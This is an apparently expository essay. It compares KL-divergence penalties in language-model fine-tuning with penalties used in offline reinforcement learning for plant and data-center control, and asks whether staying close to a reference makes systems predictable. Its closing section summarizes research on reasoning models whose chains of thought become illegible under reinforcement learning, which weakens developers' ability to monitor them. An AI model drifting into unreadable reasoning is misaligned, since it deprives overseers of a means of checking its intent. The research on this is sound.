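Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let a learned controller directly set the fan speeds and water valves of air-cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data center in China. The controller was trained on records taken at five-minute intervals, covering 20 months for one room and 15 for the other.

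The recorded actions came from PID controllers, the standard feedback controllers in industry, which adjust a setting based on how large an error is, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. Staff had tuned them by hand, conservatively, to prevent overheating. The reference behavior therefore comes from simple automatic controllers and reflects human judgment only through their tuning.

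The training objective adds one term to that of TD3+BC. The team built a model of the room's temperatures that predicts both forward and backward in time, and the added term penalizes actions for which the two predictions disagree. This is meant to help where records are sparse. The reward penalizes high temperatures, fan speed and valve opening. Each command sent during operation is the average of the controller's last five outputs, which smooths its movements.

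The team tuned α between 2.5 and 10 and found that moderate increases improved energy savings somewhat. This is the same trade-off as in the valve example, where changing α over the same range moved the opening from 40% to 70%.

The controller ran for more than 2,000 hours in total without violating the temperature limits. It reportedly cut the energy the air-cooling units used per unit of energy the servers used by 14–21%. Most of a data center's electricity goes to equipment other than these units. In one room they drew about 25 kilowatts and the servers about 550, so the largest saving there was around 1% of the servers' consumption.

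The upper end of the range is less certain than the lower end. The data center's operator first allowed the team to control only four units in each room. On three days in May, controlling these units saved 14–18% compared with PID control on the two days before. The 20% and 21% figures come from runs in October and November, when the new controller ran all the units, but they are still measured against the same two days in May. The team chose periods with similar server loads, and energy use also fell when the controller took over in the autumn. This supports a real saving but doesn't establish its size.

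Because the data center could not risk trying weaker methods, the team compared algorithms on a small test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit. CQL used little energy there but did poorly at keeping the air below the temperature limit, since being pessimistic about unfamiliar actions doesn't make it cautious about heat. The team's own method stayed within the limit in every test. It saved less energy without the time-symmetry term. The team doesn't report a version without the imitation term, so the experiments can't show how much of the safe operation came from staying close to the records.

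The study did not aim for predictability or measure it, but its plots suggest that a controller can behave in ways that are new to operators even when its training penalizes distance from the recorded actions. Under PID control, several fans ran at nearly constant speed for long periods. The learned controller adjusted the fans throughout, usually running them slower while opening the water valves further. However, PID control also made a short burst of drastic adjustments that the learned controller did not, and air temperatures on the hot side of the racks varied less under the learned controller.

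### HOFLON: start-ups and changes of product

Plant startups and product changeovers are harder to learn from records than steady operation, because they happen less often at each plant and conditions keep changing throughout. These transitions often depend on a few experienced operators, many of whom are retiring. Durkin and colleagues designed HOFLON to learn from records of past transitions and, ideally, improve on the best of them.

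HOFLON trains its value function on the total reward that followed each recorded action. It doesn't add a guess about the best next action, so it avoids the compounding error described earlier. But the controller still searches for the action with the highest estimated value while it runs, and it can choose one whose estimate is too high. HOFLON therefore needs to apply a penalty during this search.

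To build the penalty, the developers trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. For the reactor, it compresses 11 numbers describing the plant's condition and the action into four. A network trained on past runs should rebuild familiar combinations accurately and unfamiliar ones badly. The squared rebuilding error, φ, serves as the measure of unfamiliarity. At each step *k*, the controller chooses

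$$a_k = \arg\max_a \left[\,Q(s_k,a) \;-\; \lambda_1\,\varphi(s_k,a) \;-\; \lambda_2\,\|a - a_{k-1}\|^2\,\right]$$

The last term discourages large moves from the previous action. The middle term penalizes transitions that don't resemble any in the records, whereas a KL penalty depends on how often operators chose each action. If operators opened a valve fully in one start-up out of a hundred, a KL penalty would penalize a controller for doing so routinely, but HOFLON would penalize it little if the autoencoder had learned to reconstruct that case.

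A high enough estimated value outweighs the penalty, so the penalty is not a limit either. Durkin and colleagues intend this, to allow departures that promise a large gain. They set λ₁ to 0.08 for a polymer reactor and 0.45 for a paper machine, and say the weights are difficult to choose in practice.

Both tests were simulations, and the "historical" records came from simulated feedback controllers with randomly varied settings. For the reactor, the developers generated 100 start-ups of 100 hours each. HOFLON's average tracking error for polymer concentration was 0.187, compared with 0.222 for the historical runs and 0.242 for IQL. Its temperature error was also the lowest of the three. On the paper machine, HOFLON tracked ash and moisture better than both alternatives but tracked paper weight slightly worse.

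HOFLON's developers attribute IQL's weaker results, including its larger concentration error, to following the recorded actions too closely and passing up slightly unfamiliar combinations with higher estimated value. But the experiment involved no operators, so it doesn't test whether HOFLON can capture retiring operators' knowledge. Simulated benchmarks often lack operator data. *SMPL* (2022), a set of simulated manufacturing tasks, also generates its offline records with control algorithms, which experts had tuned by hand.

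HOFLON is the only case here whose design requirements mention predictability. Its controller must stay within the recorded distribution to ensure "safe and predictable behavior". The developers did not measure predictability, though, and in this requirement they equate it with resemblance to past data. They suggest running a future version alongside the existing control system and logging where its proposed moves differ. That would measure resemblance on a real plant, but not whether operators can anticipate the controller.

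### A distillation column and a thickener

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Control of Complex Chemical Processes*, Park, Shim and Lee argue that the disadvantages of online learning often outweigh its benefits in chemical plants. A compromise is to train offline and then make limited adjustments online. Bloor and colleagues describe a study by Park and colleagues that took this approach with a dividing-wall column, a distillation column whose internal wall lets it separate three products in one vessel. The controller used a recurrent network, which carries forward information from earlier readings. It learned first from historical operation and then continued learning online.

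Its algorithm, Cal-QL, is a variant of CQL for this two-stage training. Plain CQL can push the value estimates so low that ordinary results exceed them once online learning starts. The controller may then abandon a sound policy for a worse one until the estimates recover. Cal-QL stops lowering an estimate once it falls below the value of a reference policy, usually the one that produced the records. The reference policy therefore sets a floor for the value estimates but does not directly constrain the actions. Once online learning begins, new results can move the controller far from historical operation. The survey describes the study as an application of offline learning followed by fine-tuning, and does not mention predictability to operators as a goal or as something measured.

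A different team tested offline learning on a paste thickener at a copper mine, which settles solids out of a slurry. *Controlling partially observed industrial system based on offline* (2025) reports that the controller reduced the tracking error of the outlet concentration by more than 12%. The records came from a policy known to be suboptimal, so the result supports the claim that a controller can improve on its data in a real plant. The reported gain measures only control accuracy, not what the operators expected.

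### FKDPP and the 35-day trial

The best-known field trial of reinforcement learning in a chemical plant used a relative-entropy (KL divergence) term. The algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), came from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology (NAIST). It controlled a distillation column at a JSR chemical plant for 35 days in January and February 2022. Existing automatic control had not worked for this part of the process, so operators had been setting the valves by hand. The controller had to keep the product within specification and the liquid at a suitable level while using as much waste heat as possible.

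"Dynamic policy programming" is the part of the name that involves the KL divergence. At each round of learning, the algorithm looks for a policy with a high expected reward, minus a penalty for diverging from the policy of the previous round:

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_\pi \left[\,\text{expected reward of } \pi \;-\; \frac{1}{\eta}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k)\,\right]$$

A smaller η makes each change smaller. "Kernel" means that values are estimated from their similarity to earlier samples. "Factorial" means that the control variables are handled separately, which keeps the computation manageable when there are many valves.

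The reference in FKDPP is therefore the algorithm's own previous policy, not a model of the operators. The term smooths learning by preventing one misleading batch of samples from changing the controller abruptly, but it does not keep the controller close to operators' habits. Since the reference changes every round, small steps can add up to a large change, as they can when the reference is reset during language-model training.

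The 35-day run is evidence that a learned controller can steadily run part of a real plant, in a task people had been doing. The algorithm did not stay close to operator data, so the run is not evidence for that approach. Yokogawa reported on product quality, stability and energy use, but did not describe predictability to operators as an aim or report measuring it. If the operators found the controller's moves familiar, the reason would have been the task and the reward, or the five weeks they spent watching it.

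## Is it the same tool in both places?

RLHF penalizes a language model using the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, while TD3+BC penalizes a plant controller using the squared distance between two valve positions. The two formulas agree up to a constant factor if the actions of the trained policy and the reference policy follow bell curves of equal width.

### From KL divergence to squared distance

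Suppose that in some situation the operators' valve settings follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean *m* and standard deviation σ. The trained controller's settings have the same σ but a different mean, μ. The constants in front of the two curves cancel, so the log-ratio for a setting *a* is

$$\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)} = \frac{(a-m)^2 - (a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The KL divergence is the average of this over the controller's own settings. The average of (*a* − μ)² is the controller's variance, σ². The average of (*a* − *m*)² is σ² + (μ − *m*)², because the settings scatter around a point that is already μ − *m* away from the operators' mean. The variances cancel, which leaves

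$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{(\mu-m)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

A penalty of β per nat is therefore a squared-distance penalty with weight β/(2σ²). TD3+BC measures distance from each recorded action instead of from the mean of the recorded actions, but the result is the same because the average squared distance from the actions equals the squared distance from their mean plus their variance, which the controller cannot change.

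The assumption of equal spread matters. If the operators' standard deviation is σ_ref and the controller's is σ, the formula becomes

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln\frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-m)^2}{2\sigma_{\mathrm{ref}}^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

If the operators' settings have a spread of 2 points and a controller's have a spread of 1, the controller's divergence from the operators is 0.32 nats even when the distance between their means is zero. The KL penalty thus discourages a controller from being more consistent than the operators. TD3+BC's policy gives one exact setting in each situation, so its spread is zero and its divergence from any bell curve is infinite. To interpret its penalty as a KL penalty, we have to assume a fixed amount of noise around each setting.

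### Three points on a valve

Suppose the controller opens the coolant valve three percentage points further than the operators did on average. If the operators' settings have a standard deviation of σ = 2 points, the divergence is 3²/(2 × 2²), or 1.1 nats. If σ = 0.5 points, it is 3²/(2 × 0.5²), or 18 nats. At β = 0.5, the penalty for the same three-point difference is 0.56 units of reward in the first case and 9 in the second.

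The spread also determines how far the controller will move. If each extra point of opening raises the estimated value by *g*, the best shift is *g*σ²/β. With *g* and β both at 0.5, the shift is 4 points when σ = 2 and 0.25 points when σ = 0.5.

The penalty is therefore loose where operators disagree. This is reasonable if they disagree because the setting hardly matters, but risky if they disagree because nobody knows the best setting or because each of them was reacting to something the instruments did not record. The valve records can look the same in all three cases. In the earlier example, one shift kept the valve at 10% and the other at 50%. A bell curve fitted to both has a mean of 30% and a σ of 20 points, so a controller centered on either shift's setting has a divergence of 0.5 nats, while one centered on 30%, which nobody used, has none.

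TD3+BC gives a three-point departure the same penalty everywhere. This is equivalent to a KL penalty whose β is sixteen times higher where σ = 2 than where σ = 0.5. Engineers who choose between the two penalties are therefore also choosing whether to penalize the same departure more where operators agree.

Language models show the same pattern. A reference model may be almost certain how a half-written word ends but spread its probability over dozens of ways to begin a reply. Always choosing an opening that the reference uses 25% of the time adds only ln 4, or 1.4 nats, to the divergence, compared with 6.9 nats for a one-in-a-thousand choice. The penalty therefore strongly discourages misspellings but only weakly discourages the model from settling on one claim where the reference was undecided.

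### Penalties in model predictive control

Process engineers used squared penalties on valve movements long before RLHF. In model predictive control (MPC), a program uses a model of the plant to predict its outputs over a number of future intervals. It chooses the input adjustments with the lowest total cost, applies the first of them, and solves the problem again at the next interval. MathWorks' *QP Optimization Problem for Linear MPC* lists four costs: the distance of outputs from their setpoints, the distance of inputs from target values, the size of input moves, and violations of constraints. For an input *u*, such as a valve position, the target and move costs at step *k* are

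$$\left(\frac{w}{s}\right)^2 (u_k - u_{\mathrm{target}})^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left(\frac{w'}{s}\right)^2 (u_k - u_{k-1})^2$$

where *w* and *w′* are weights and *s* is a scale factor in the input's own units. If *s* equals σ and *w*² equals β/2, the target cost is exactly β times the KL divergence from a bell curve centered on the target.

The scale factor is constant, however, whereas the spread of operators' actions changes with the situation. The target is also a preferred operating point, which need not match what operators usually did. A plant with more inputs than outputs can hold the same outputs with many combinations of inputs, so engineers choose targets for the spare inputs for economic or operational reasons, as MathWorks' *Setting Targets for Manipulated Variables* explains.

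The move penalty, which also appears in HOFLON, uses the previous setting as its reference, so it limits how fast the valve moves but not how far it ends up from where it started. A single 30-point move has a squared size of 900, while thirty one-point moves reach the same position and their squares add up to 30. Language-model training has a similar weakness when developers reset the reference.

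In their survey of industrial MPC, Qin and Badgwell (2003) report that engineers at Shell Oil developed dynamic matrix control in the early 1970s and first applied it in 1973. They explain that its penalty on input moves made the moves smaller and the plant's response less aggressive, which gave some robustness to errors in the plant model. Penalties in offline reinforcement learning serve a similar purpose, since in both cases an optimizer works from an imperfect estimate and the penalty limits how aggressively it optimizes. But the penalty on input moves is the same whether or not the model is accurate, while a penalty based on the operators' records can be stronger where the records show little variety.

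### A shared theory

KL control is a branch of control theory in which the cost of control is a KL divergence. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, Todorov starts with the probabilities of a system's next states if nobody intervenes. A controller can change these probabilities, at a cost equal to the KL divergence of the new distribution from the original. If *p*(*x′*) is the uncontrolled probability of next state *x′* and *v*(*x′*) is the total future cost from there, the best controlled probability is proportional to *p*(*x′*)exp(−*v*(*x′*)). This is the closed form from RLHF, with the uncontrolled system in place of the reference model.

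*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) illustrates the trade-off with a fair coin that carries a penalty of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Leaving the coin alone gives an average penalty of 0.5. Forcing it to land on tails every time gives a divergence penalty of ln 2, or 0.69. The lowest total, 0.38, comes from biasing the coin so that heads comes up 27% of the time, which gives 0.27 for heads and 0.11 for divergence.

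Todorov chose this cost to make the problem easier to solve, not to keep the system safe or its behavior familiar to people. After an exponential transformation, the equation for the future cost becomes linear. The reference was a random walk or a physical system drifting under noise, rather than anyone's behavior.

The same paper connects KL control to squared penalties. If the noise is Gaussian and the control *u* shifts the system without changing its spread, the KL divergence over a short interval *h* is *hu*²/(2σ²), a standard quadratic cost of control. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, derive an equivalent cost for several controls at once.

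Kappen's earlier paper, *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, already makes the point of the valve example, that control is penalized heavily in directions with little noise and lightly in noisy ones. It lists chemical plants among its possible applications. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) traces this line of work to model predictive path integral control, which, like MPC, replans at every step.

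Someone still has to choose how much noise the reference has. Matsubara, Gómez and Kappen, in *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models*, built their reference by driving simulated robots with random inputs. They expected that too little noise would leave most possible states unvisited and that too much would produce a model with unrealistic movements. In a plant, operators set the spread of the reference unintentionally.

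In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) brought KL control to models that generate sequences. They trained a network to predict the next note in a melody and kept a fixed copy as the reference. They then trained another copy to follow rules of music theory while penalizing its divergence from the reference. Their objective was the reward divided by a constant *c*, minus the divergence, so *c* corresponds to β. Listeners rated the resulting melodies more pleasing than the original network's. The team also used the method to generate molecules.

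*Sequence Tutor* gives two main reasons for the penalty, both familiar from RLHF: the reward can't be fully trusted, and the model should keep what it has learned. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) cites both *Sequence Tutor* and the 2009 paper by Kappen and colleagues.

The shared theory supports calling the penalties the same tool mathematically. It is weaker evidence that they share a history, because Shell's engineers were penalizing valve moves three decades before KL control. The theory showed that some existing quadratic penalties could be read as divergences.

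### Where the two uses differ

| | Language model in RLHF | Plant controller trained offline |
|---|---|---|
| **Main error guarded against** | A flawed reward | Unreliable value estimates for untried actions |
| **Reference** | A model that gives exact probabilities | An estimate fitted to the historian |
| **Actions** | Tokens from a fixed list | Continuous moves within physical limits |
| **Feedback** | A text that grows by the chosen token | A process with inertia, delays and disturbances |
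| **Does the reference stay fixed?** | Yes, unless developers reset it | The fitted model can, but the plant and its operators change |

RLHF developers can sample replies from the new policy and ask people whether the high-scoring ones are good. Engineers training a plant controller offline can't test the new policy on the plant as they train it, so the controller can fail even with an exact reward, such as the distance from a target temperature.

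A reference policy can guard against bad value estimates without resembling human behavior. Jaques and colleagues describe G-learning, an earlier method that counters overestimated values by penalizing divergence from a uniform policy, which gives every action the same probability. A uniform policy would not keep an offline controller near the actions in its records, though, because it favors tried actions no more than untried ones.

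Language-model developers have the reference's exact probabilities, but plant engineers have to estimate the operators' probabilities, and the formula magnifies errors in σ by squaring it. If the operators' true σ is 1 point and the fitted model gives 2, a three-point departure comes out as 1.1 nats instead of 4.5.

Squared distance measures how far a valve has moved, but it has no direct counterpart for tokens, which have no distances between them. Replacing "open" with either "widen" or "close" changes one token, and the KL penalty depends only on how likely the reference was to write each word. On a valve, KL divergence can greatly exaggerate a small physical change. If an automatic controller held the valve position to a standard deviation of 0.05 points, moving it by half a point gives a KL divergence of 50 nats, although the temperature may hardly change.

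Actions also have less predictable effects in a plant than in a language model. As Jaques and colleagues note, the text so far and the chosen token fully determine the next state of the text, so a penalty on a language model's actions is also a penalty on the text that users read. In a simple plant example from Bloor and colleagues, a high coolant flow lowers the temperature 90% of the time, and a disturbance leaves it unchanged the other 10%. A penalty on valve moves does not directly limit the temperatures that follow.

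Todorov's original penalty applied to the resulting states, so it would avoid the exaggeration in the half-point example. But using it on a plant requires a model of the process. His continuous version also assumes that random disturbances act through the same channels as the controls. This assumption can fail on a reactor, where a change in feed composition can have effects that no movement of the coolant valve can reproduce.

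Finally, a stored language model always gives the same probabilities for the same text. A fitted model of operators can also stay fixed while the plant changes, which is why the DeepThermal team left out older records. But once the controller is running the plant, new records describe the controller's own behavior, so refitting the reference to them has the same effect as resetting the reference in language-model training.

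### Which lessons carry over

In both fields, β is hard to interpret without knowing how widely the reference policy spreads its probability across actions. An average divergence can combine large departures where that distribution is broad with tiny ones where it is narrow. Before relying on the penalty, developers and engineers should look for situations where the distribution is broad and a mistake would be serious.

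MPC's experience with weights is also relevant to language models. Qin and Badgwell write that as control problems grew, engineers found it hard to translate their requirements into relative weights in one objective. Pulling inputs toward their targets could worsen violations of output limits. To address this, the product IDCOM-M optimized the outputs first, within hard limits on the inputs, and then used any remaining freedom to optimize the inputs. It also ranked its hard constraints by priority. UC Santa Barbara's *Overall Objectives of Model Predictive Control* likewise lists preventing constraint violations first and preventing excessive input movement third.

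RLHF also combines different aims in one sum, so the same warning applies. The remedy is harder to transfer because a program can check a temperature against a limit, but developers have no comparable measurement of whether a reply is misleading.

Numerical settings from one field aren't sensible starting points for the other. DeepSeek's coefficient of 0.001 applies to log-ratios of token probabilities and a particular reward scale, while TD3+BC's α of 2.5 applies to squared distances and normalized value estimates.

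The case for dropping the penalty doesn't carry over to plant control either. For reasoning models, that case depends on a reward that is hard to exploit and on the freedom to try new answers. An offline plant controller can't try new actions, so it needs a penalty or some other form of caution even when its reward has no flaws.

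## Does staying close make a system predictable to people?

The best argument that it does follows from the definition of KL divergence. Suppose an observer expects a system to follow the reference policy. A standard measure of the observer's surprise at an action is the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gave it. An action that the observer was certain of has zero surprise, and a one-in-a-hundred action has 4.6 nats. The average surprise over everything the system does is

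$$-\sum_a \pi(a)\ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_a \pi(a)\ln \pi(a)}_{H(\pi)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}}_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

The first term, *H*, is the system's entropy, which measures how random its choices are. This much surprise would remain even if the observer knew the system's exact probabilities. The second term, the KL divergence, is the extra surprise from expecting the reference policy instead. A penalty of β per nat therefore applies to exactly this extra surprise.

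In the earlier valve example, the trained controller fully opened the valve twenty times as often as the operators did. An operator watching a colleague has an average surprise of 0.54 nats. When the same operator watches the controller, the average is 1.39 nats, of which 0.95 is the controller's entropy and 0.44 is its divergence from the operators' behavior. Lowering the divergence would help this operator without any new operator training, because the operator has already learned what to expect from colleagues over years in the control room.

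### The penalty favors randomness

The same identity shows a weakness in the argument. The divergence equals the observer's surprise minus the system's entropy, so a controller can reduce it by being less surprising or more random. A controller that always leaves the valve alone, as operators did 80% of the time, would surprise the operator by only 0.22 nats on average, less than half as much as a colleague does. Its divergence is also 0.22 nats. A controller that copies the operators' mixture of actions is harder to predict, yet its divergence, and therefore its penalty, is zero.

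Suppose the reference policy chooses uniformly among five actions. One controller copies it exactly, and another always picks the same action.

| | Own entropy | Divergence from reference | Average surprise at first | Average surprise once learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the reference | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Always picks one action | 0 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0 |

Both controllers surprise an observer who expects the reference by ln 5, or 1.61 nats, but the observer can learn to predict only the second. If the observer starts by giving every move equal odds and updates them with a simple counting rule, the surprise at the second controller falls to 0.31 nats after ten moves and 0.04 after a hundred. At β = 0.5, the penalty nevertheless deducts 0.8 units of reward from the second controller at every decision and nothing from the first.

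Real operators are rarely this random, but they can look random in the plant's recorded data. An operator might open the valve because a pump made a noise that the instruments did not record. A colleague who heard the same noise would have expected the move. A controller that copies only how often operators make such moves will make them at random, so it is less predictable than they are. Engineers can remove this randomness by having the controller always take its most probable action, although the penalty does not encourage this.

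### Whose expectations?

The argument also assumes that the observer expects the reference policy, but operators' expectations don't come from a fitted statistical model. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013) describes an operator's mental model as a collection of inferences about the system, which starts from training and changes with experience. This mental model is incomplete for any system of ordinary size, because the system can behave in too many ways for anyone to know them all. If an operator expects probabilities *q*, their average surprise is *H*(π) plus the divergence of π from *q*, but the penalty applies to the divergence from π_ref.

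A controller can match its reference exactly and still surprise operators when shifts have different habits. Suppose the day shift leaves the valve alone 90% of the time and opens it slightly 10% of the time, while the night shift does the reverse. A reference fitted to equal amounts of data from both shifts gives each action 50%. A controller that copies this reference has zero divergence from it, but surprises an operator on either shift by 1.20 nats on average, compared with 0.33 nats for a colleague on the same shift.

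A separate reference for each shift would solve the problem in this example, but individuals also differ. *Fractional Order Modeling of Human Operator Behavior with Second Order Controlled Plant* (2016) cites experiments in which people monitoring instruments scanned them in different patterns, and each person's pattern changed from time to time.

A controller with a low average divergence can also make rare moves that surprise operators, and someone who has to be ready to take over will care more about those moves than about the average. Suppose a controller matches the operators except that, once in a thousand decisions, it makes a move that they made once in a million. Its divergence is only about 0.006 nats per decision, but each of these moves has a surprisal of 13.8 nats under the operators' policy. At one decision a minute, this happens about ten times a week.

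### Predictability against legibility

An observer may also want a system to be legible, so that its behavior reveals its objective. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) treats legibility as inferring a robot's goal from its path, and predictability as inferring its path from its goal. The paper's experiments confirmed that the two can conflict. In an example from Robohub's *Planning robot motions that humans can relate to*, a robot reaching for the object on the right makes its goal clear sooner if it exaggerates the movement to the right.

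The same conflict can arise at the reactor. Suppose operators open the valve slightly 90% of the time and sharply 1% of the time when countering a disturbance. When starting a change of product, they open it slightly 80% of the time and sharply 15% of the time. If the two purposes are equally common, an observer who sees a slight opening should put the chance of a product change at 47%, barely different from the 50% they would assume before seeing the valve move. After a sharp opening, they should put it at 94%.

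A controller could therefore signal every product change by opening the valve sharply. But the penalty discourages this clearer signal, because the controller's divergence from what operators do during product changes would be ln(1/0.15), or 1.9 nats, compared with 0.2 nats if it always opened the valve slightly.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, tested how far a robot can usefully depart from the motion an observer expects in order to make its intent clearer. Their algorithm made motion more legible while limiting this departure. In studies with novice users, legibility rose significantly within the limit, but beyond it the motion became confusing and people were significantly less confident that they knew the robot's intent.

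This is good evidence that limiting unexpected behavior can help people, but it supports the KL penalty only indirectly. The robot had a separate objective for communicating its goal, and the limit was on distance from the motion people would expect, which may not match a record of what people did.

### Human-like play in games

Few experiments on KL penalties and people ask people to predict what the system will do. Most measure how closely the system resembles humans or how well it performs alongside them.

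*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* combined search with models that imitate human players. In chess and Go, the program simulated 50 continuations before each move, and a KL term kept its choice close to the imitation model's. For chess players rated 1900–1999 on Lichess, the imitation model's favorite move matched the human's move 53.2% of the time, and the best regularized search matched it 54.3% of the time. In professional Go games, the match rate rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. When the KL term was too weak, the search matched human moves less often than the imitation model did in both games. The search also made the program much stronger. Some settings won more than 90% of games against the imitation model while still improving the match rate.

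The same paper also reports tests in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory and need one another's support. In this version, players could communicate only through their moves. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the program predicted human moves about as well as the imitation model and scored 1.4 times as much. DORA, a program that learned from scratch by playing itself, matched only 29.1% of human orders. A related program that started from human data matched 37.8%, which suggests that starting from human data is not enough to keep play human-like.

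These figures measure how well a program predicts people, so they are only indirect evidence of how well people can predict the program. They do show how unpredictable a program would remain after imitating people successfully. The best chess model missed 46% of the human moves, so an observer who relied on it to predict a perfect copy of those players would also miss about 46% of the copy's moves.

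For *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had six anonymous humans and one program. The team had trained two versions of one program, Diplodocus, with a KL penalty toward human play. These versions averaged 27% and 26% of the points, where an equal share would be 14%. They ranked first and third of 43 by Elo rating, and DORA ranked 32nd. The margins of error are wide, and the team does not claim to have shown that Diplodocus beats the best humans. Three experts also reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and each chose a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

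People could work with Diplodocus, but perhaps mainly because it predicted what they would do. When planning, it modeled all the players with penalty coefficients ranging from 0.0001 to 0.1. After the first turn, it chose its own moves with a coefficient of 0.0001, which held them only loosely to human play. Diplomacy also gives players a reason to be unpredictable, since everyone moves at once and an opponent who guesses a move can counter it. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the other players could anticipate Diplodocus.

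The card game Hanabi is a better test because it is fully cooperative. Two players see each other's cards but not their own, and each has to work out what the other's hints mean. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) built piKL3, a program that used KL regularization in modeling human players, learning to play with them, and searching for moves during play. They compared it with an unregularized program that had learned to play with an imitation model.

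Fifty-six people of mixed skill played one game with each program and one with a human expert they didn't know. They averaged 17.2 points out of 25 with piKL3, 16.7 with the other program and 14.5 with the expert. The difference between the two programs was not statistically significant. Experts then played more than 110 games with each program and averaged 22.2 with piKL3 and 21.2 with the other (p = 0.097). At best, these results suggest that people score higher with piKL3, and the experiment did not separate the effects of the three stages.

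The most telling result for predictability came from pairs of human experts, who averaged 23.1 points, compared with 19.3 for experts paired with piKL3 in the same experiment. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts are more predictable to one another because they have settled on a few well-known sets of conventions. Both experts in a pair know these conventions, whereas a penalty affects only the program's play.

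Games with people are expensive to organize, so researchers often use stand-ins. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) scores Hanabi programs by pairing them with models trained on human games, but states that ultimately validating these models requires games with real people.

### Human-like driving

Driving research also relies on stand-ins for people. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained simulated cars on 200 traffic scenes and penalized them for diverging from a model built from 30 minutes of human driving. The penalty cut the cars' average displacement from the human drivers' recorded positions from 1.32 to 0.54, and the cars reached their destinations only about 1% less often. On 10,000 new scenes in which the other vehicles replayed recordings, the collision rate fell from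 27.3% to 14.7%, but the rate of leaving the road rose from 7.0% to 9.3%.

In the larger 2026 experiment by Cornelisse and colleagues, cars trained without the penalty followed roughly human routes but drove much too fast. The penalty reduced their average error from 13.3 to 5.6 meters along the direction of travel and from 2.4 to 1.3 meters sideways. Cars trained with it also kept longer following distances and yielded at intersections. Drivers rely on such habits when they judge a gap in traffic, so people would plausibly find the cars trained with the penalty easier to anticipate, but the tests included no people.

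In the same experiment, the most human-like model was not the safest. An imitation model trained on 52 days of driving scored highest on a standard measure of realism, at 0.755 compared with 0.725 for cars regularized with 30 minutes of data. But it caused at-fault collisions in 1.6% of scenes, more than twice the regularized cars' rate.

### Does a penalty keep a model's reasoning readable?

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, which developers can read for signs of what the model is about to do. Readable reasoning is therefore one way to make a model predictable. Training that rewards only correct answers does nothing directly to keep those steps readable.

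Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, evaluated 14 models. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and the model QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent answers. Claude models' reasoning was more readable. Jose suspects that reinforcement learning causes the unreadable text, because DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1 and R1-Zero, almost never writes this way. Accuracy dropped heavily when models had to answer using only the readable parts of their reasoning. But across repeated answers to the same question, Jose found no real correlation between unreadable reasoning and performance.

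Part of the effect may come from how a provider runs the model. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated Jose's R1 test with a different provider and got an average illegibility score of 2.30, compared with 4.30 in the original. No example scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original.

A KL penalty does not guarantee readable reasoning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with one, and the model's reasoning was still hard to read. But the penalty was weak, and the developers kept resetting the reference policy. A stronger penalty toward a fixed reference might have kept the reasoning more readable.

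Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, argue that keeping reasoning readable must lower performance. They define language drift as the KL divergence between human language and the model, covering the reasoning and the answer together. They average it over what humans would write, whereas the usual penalty averages over what the model writes. They prove that if the reward depends only on the answer, any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. To get the highest reward, a model must always give the answer most likely to be correct. Humans sometimes give other answers, so a model that never does has infinite drift.

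The theorem is weaker evidence about readability than it seems, because a model's drift can be large even when people can read every word it writes. Suppose people answer a question correctly 60% of the time. A model that reasons in ordinary language but answers correctly 99.9% of the time has a drift of about 2.1 nats, and its drift grows without limit as its accuracy approaches 100%. If drift is measured in the direction that RLHF penalizes, always giving the correct answer in ordinary language adds only ln(1/0.6), or about 0.5 nats.

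Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers. They still count it as language drift, because a model that writes reasoning for a wrong answer but then gives the right one has changed what that reasoning means. They have not yet tested the theorem experimentally.

Researchers trained three small models on school mathematics problems, both with reinforcement learning and by fine-tuning on worked examples, five times each. Other language models then read part of the reasoning, without the question, and guessed the trained model's answer. Reinforcement learning made the reasoning harder to follow for the Llama and Gemma models but not for Qwen. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering. Separately trained copies of Llama and Gemma were also worse at following one another's reasoning after reinforcement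 learning than after fine-tuning.

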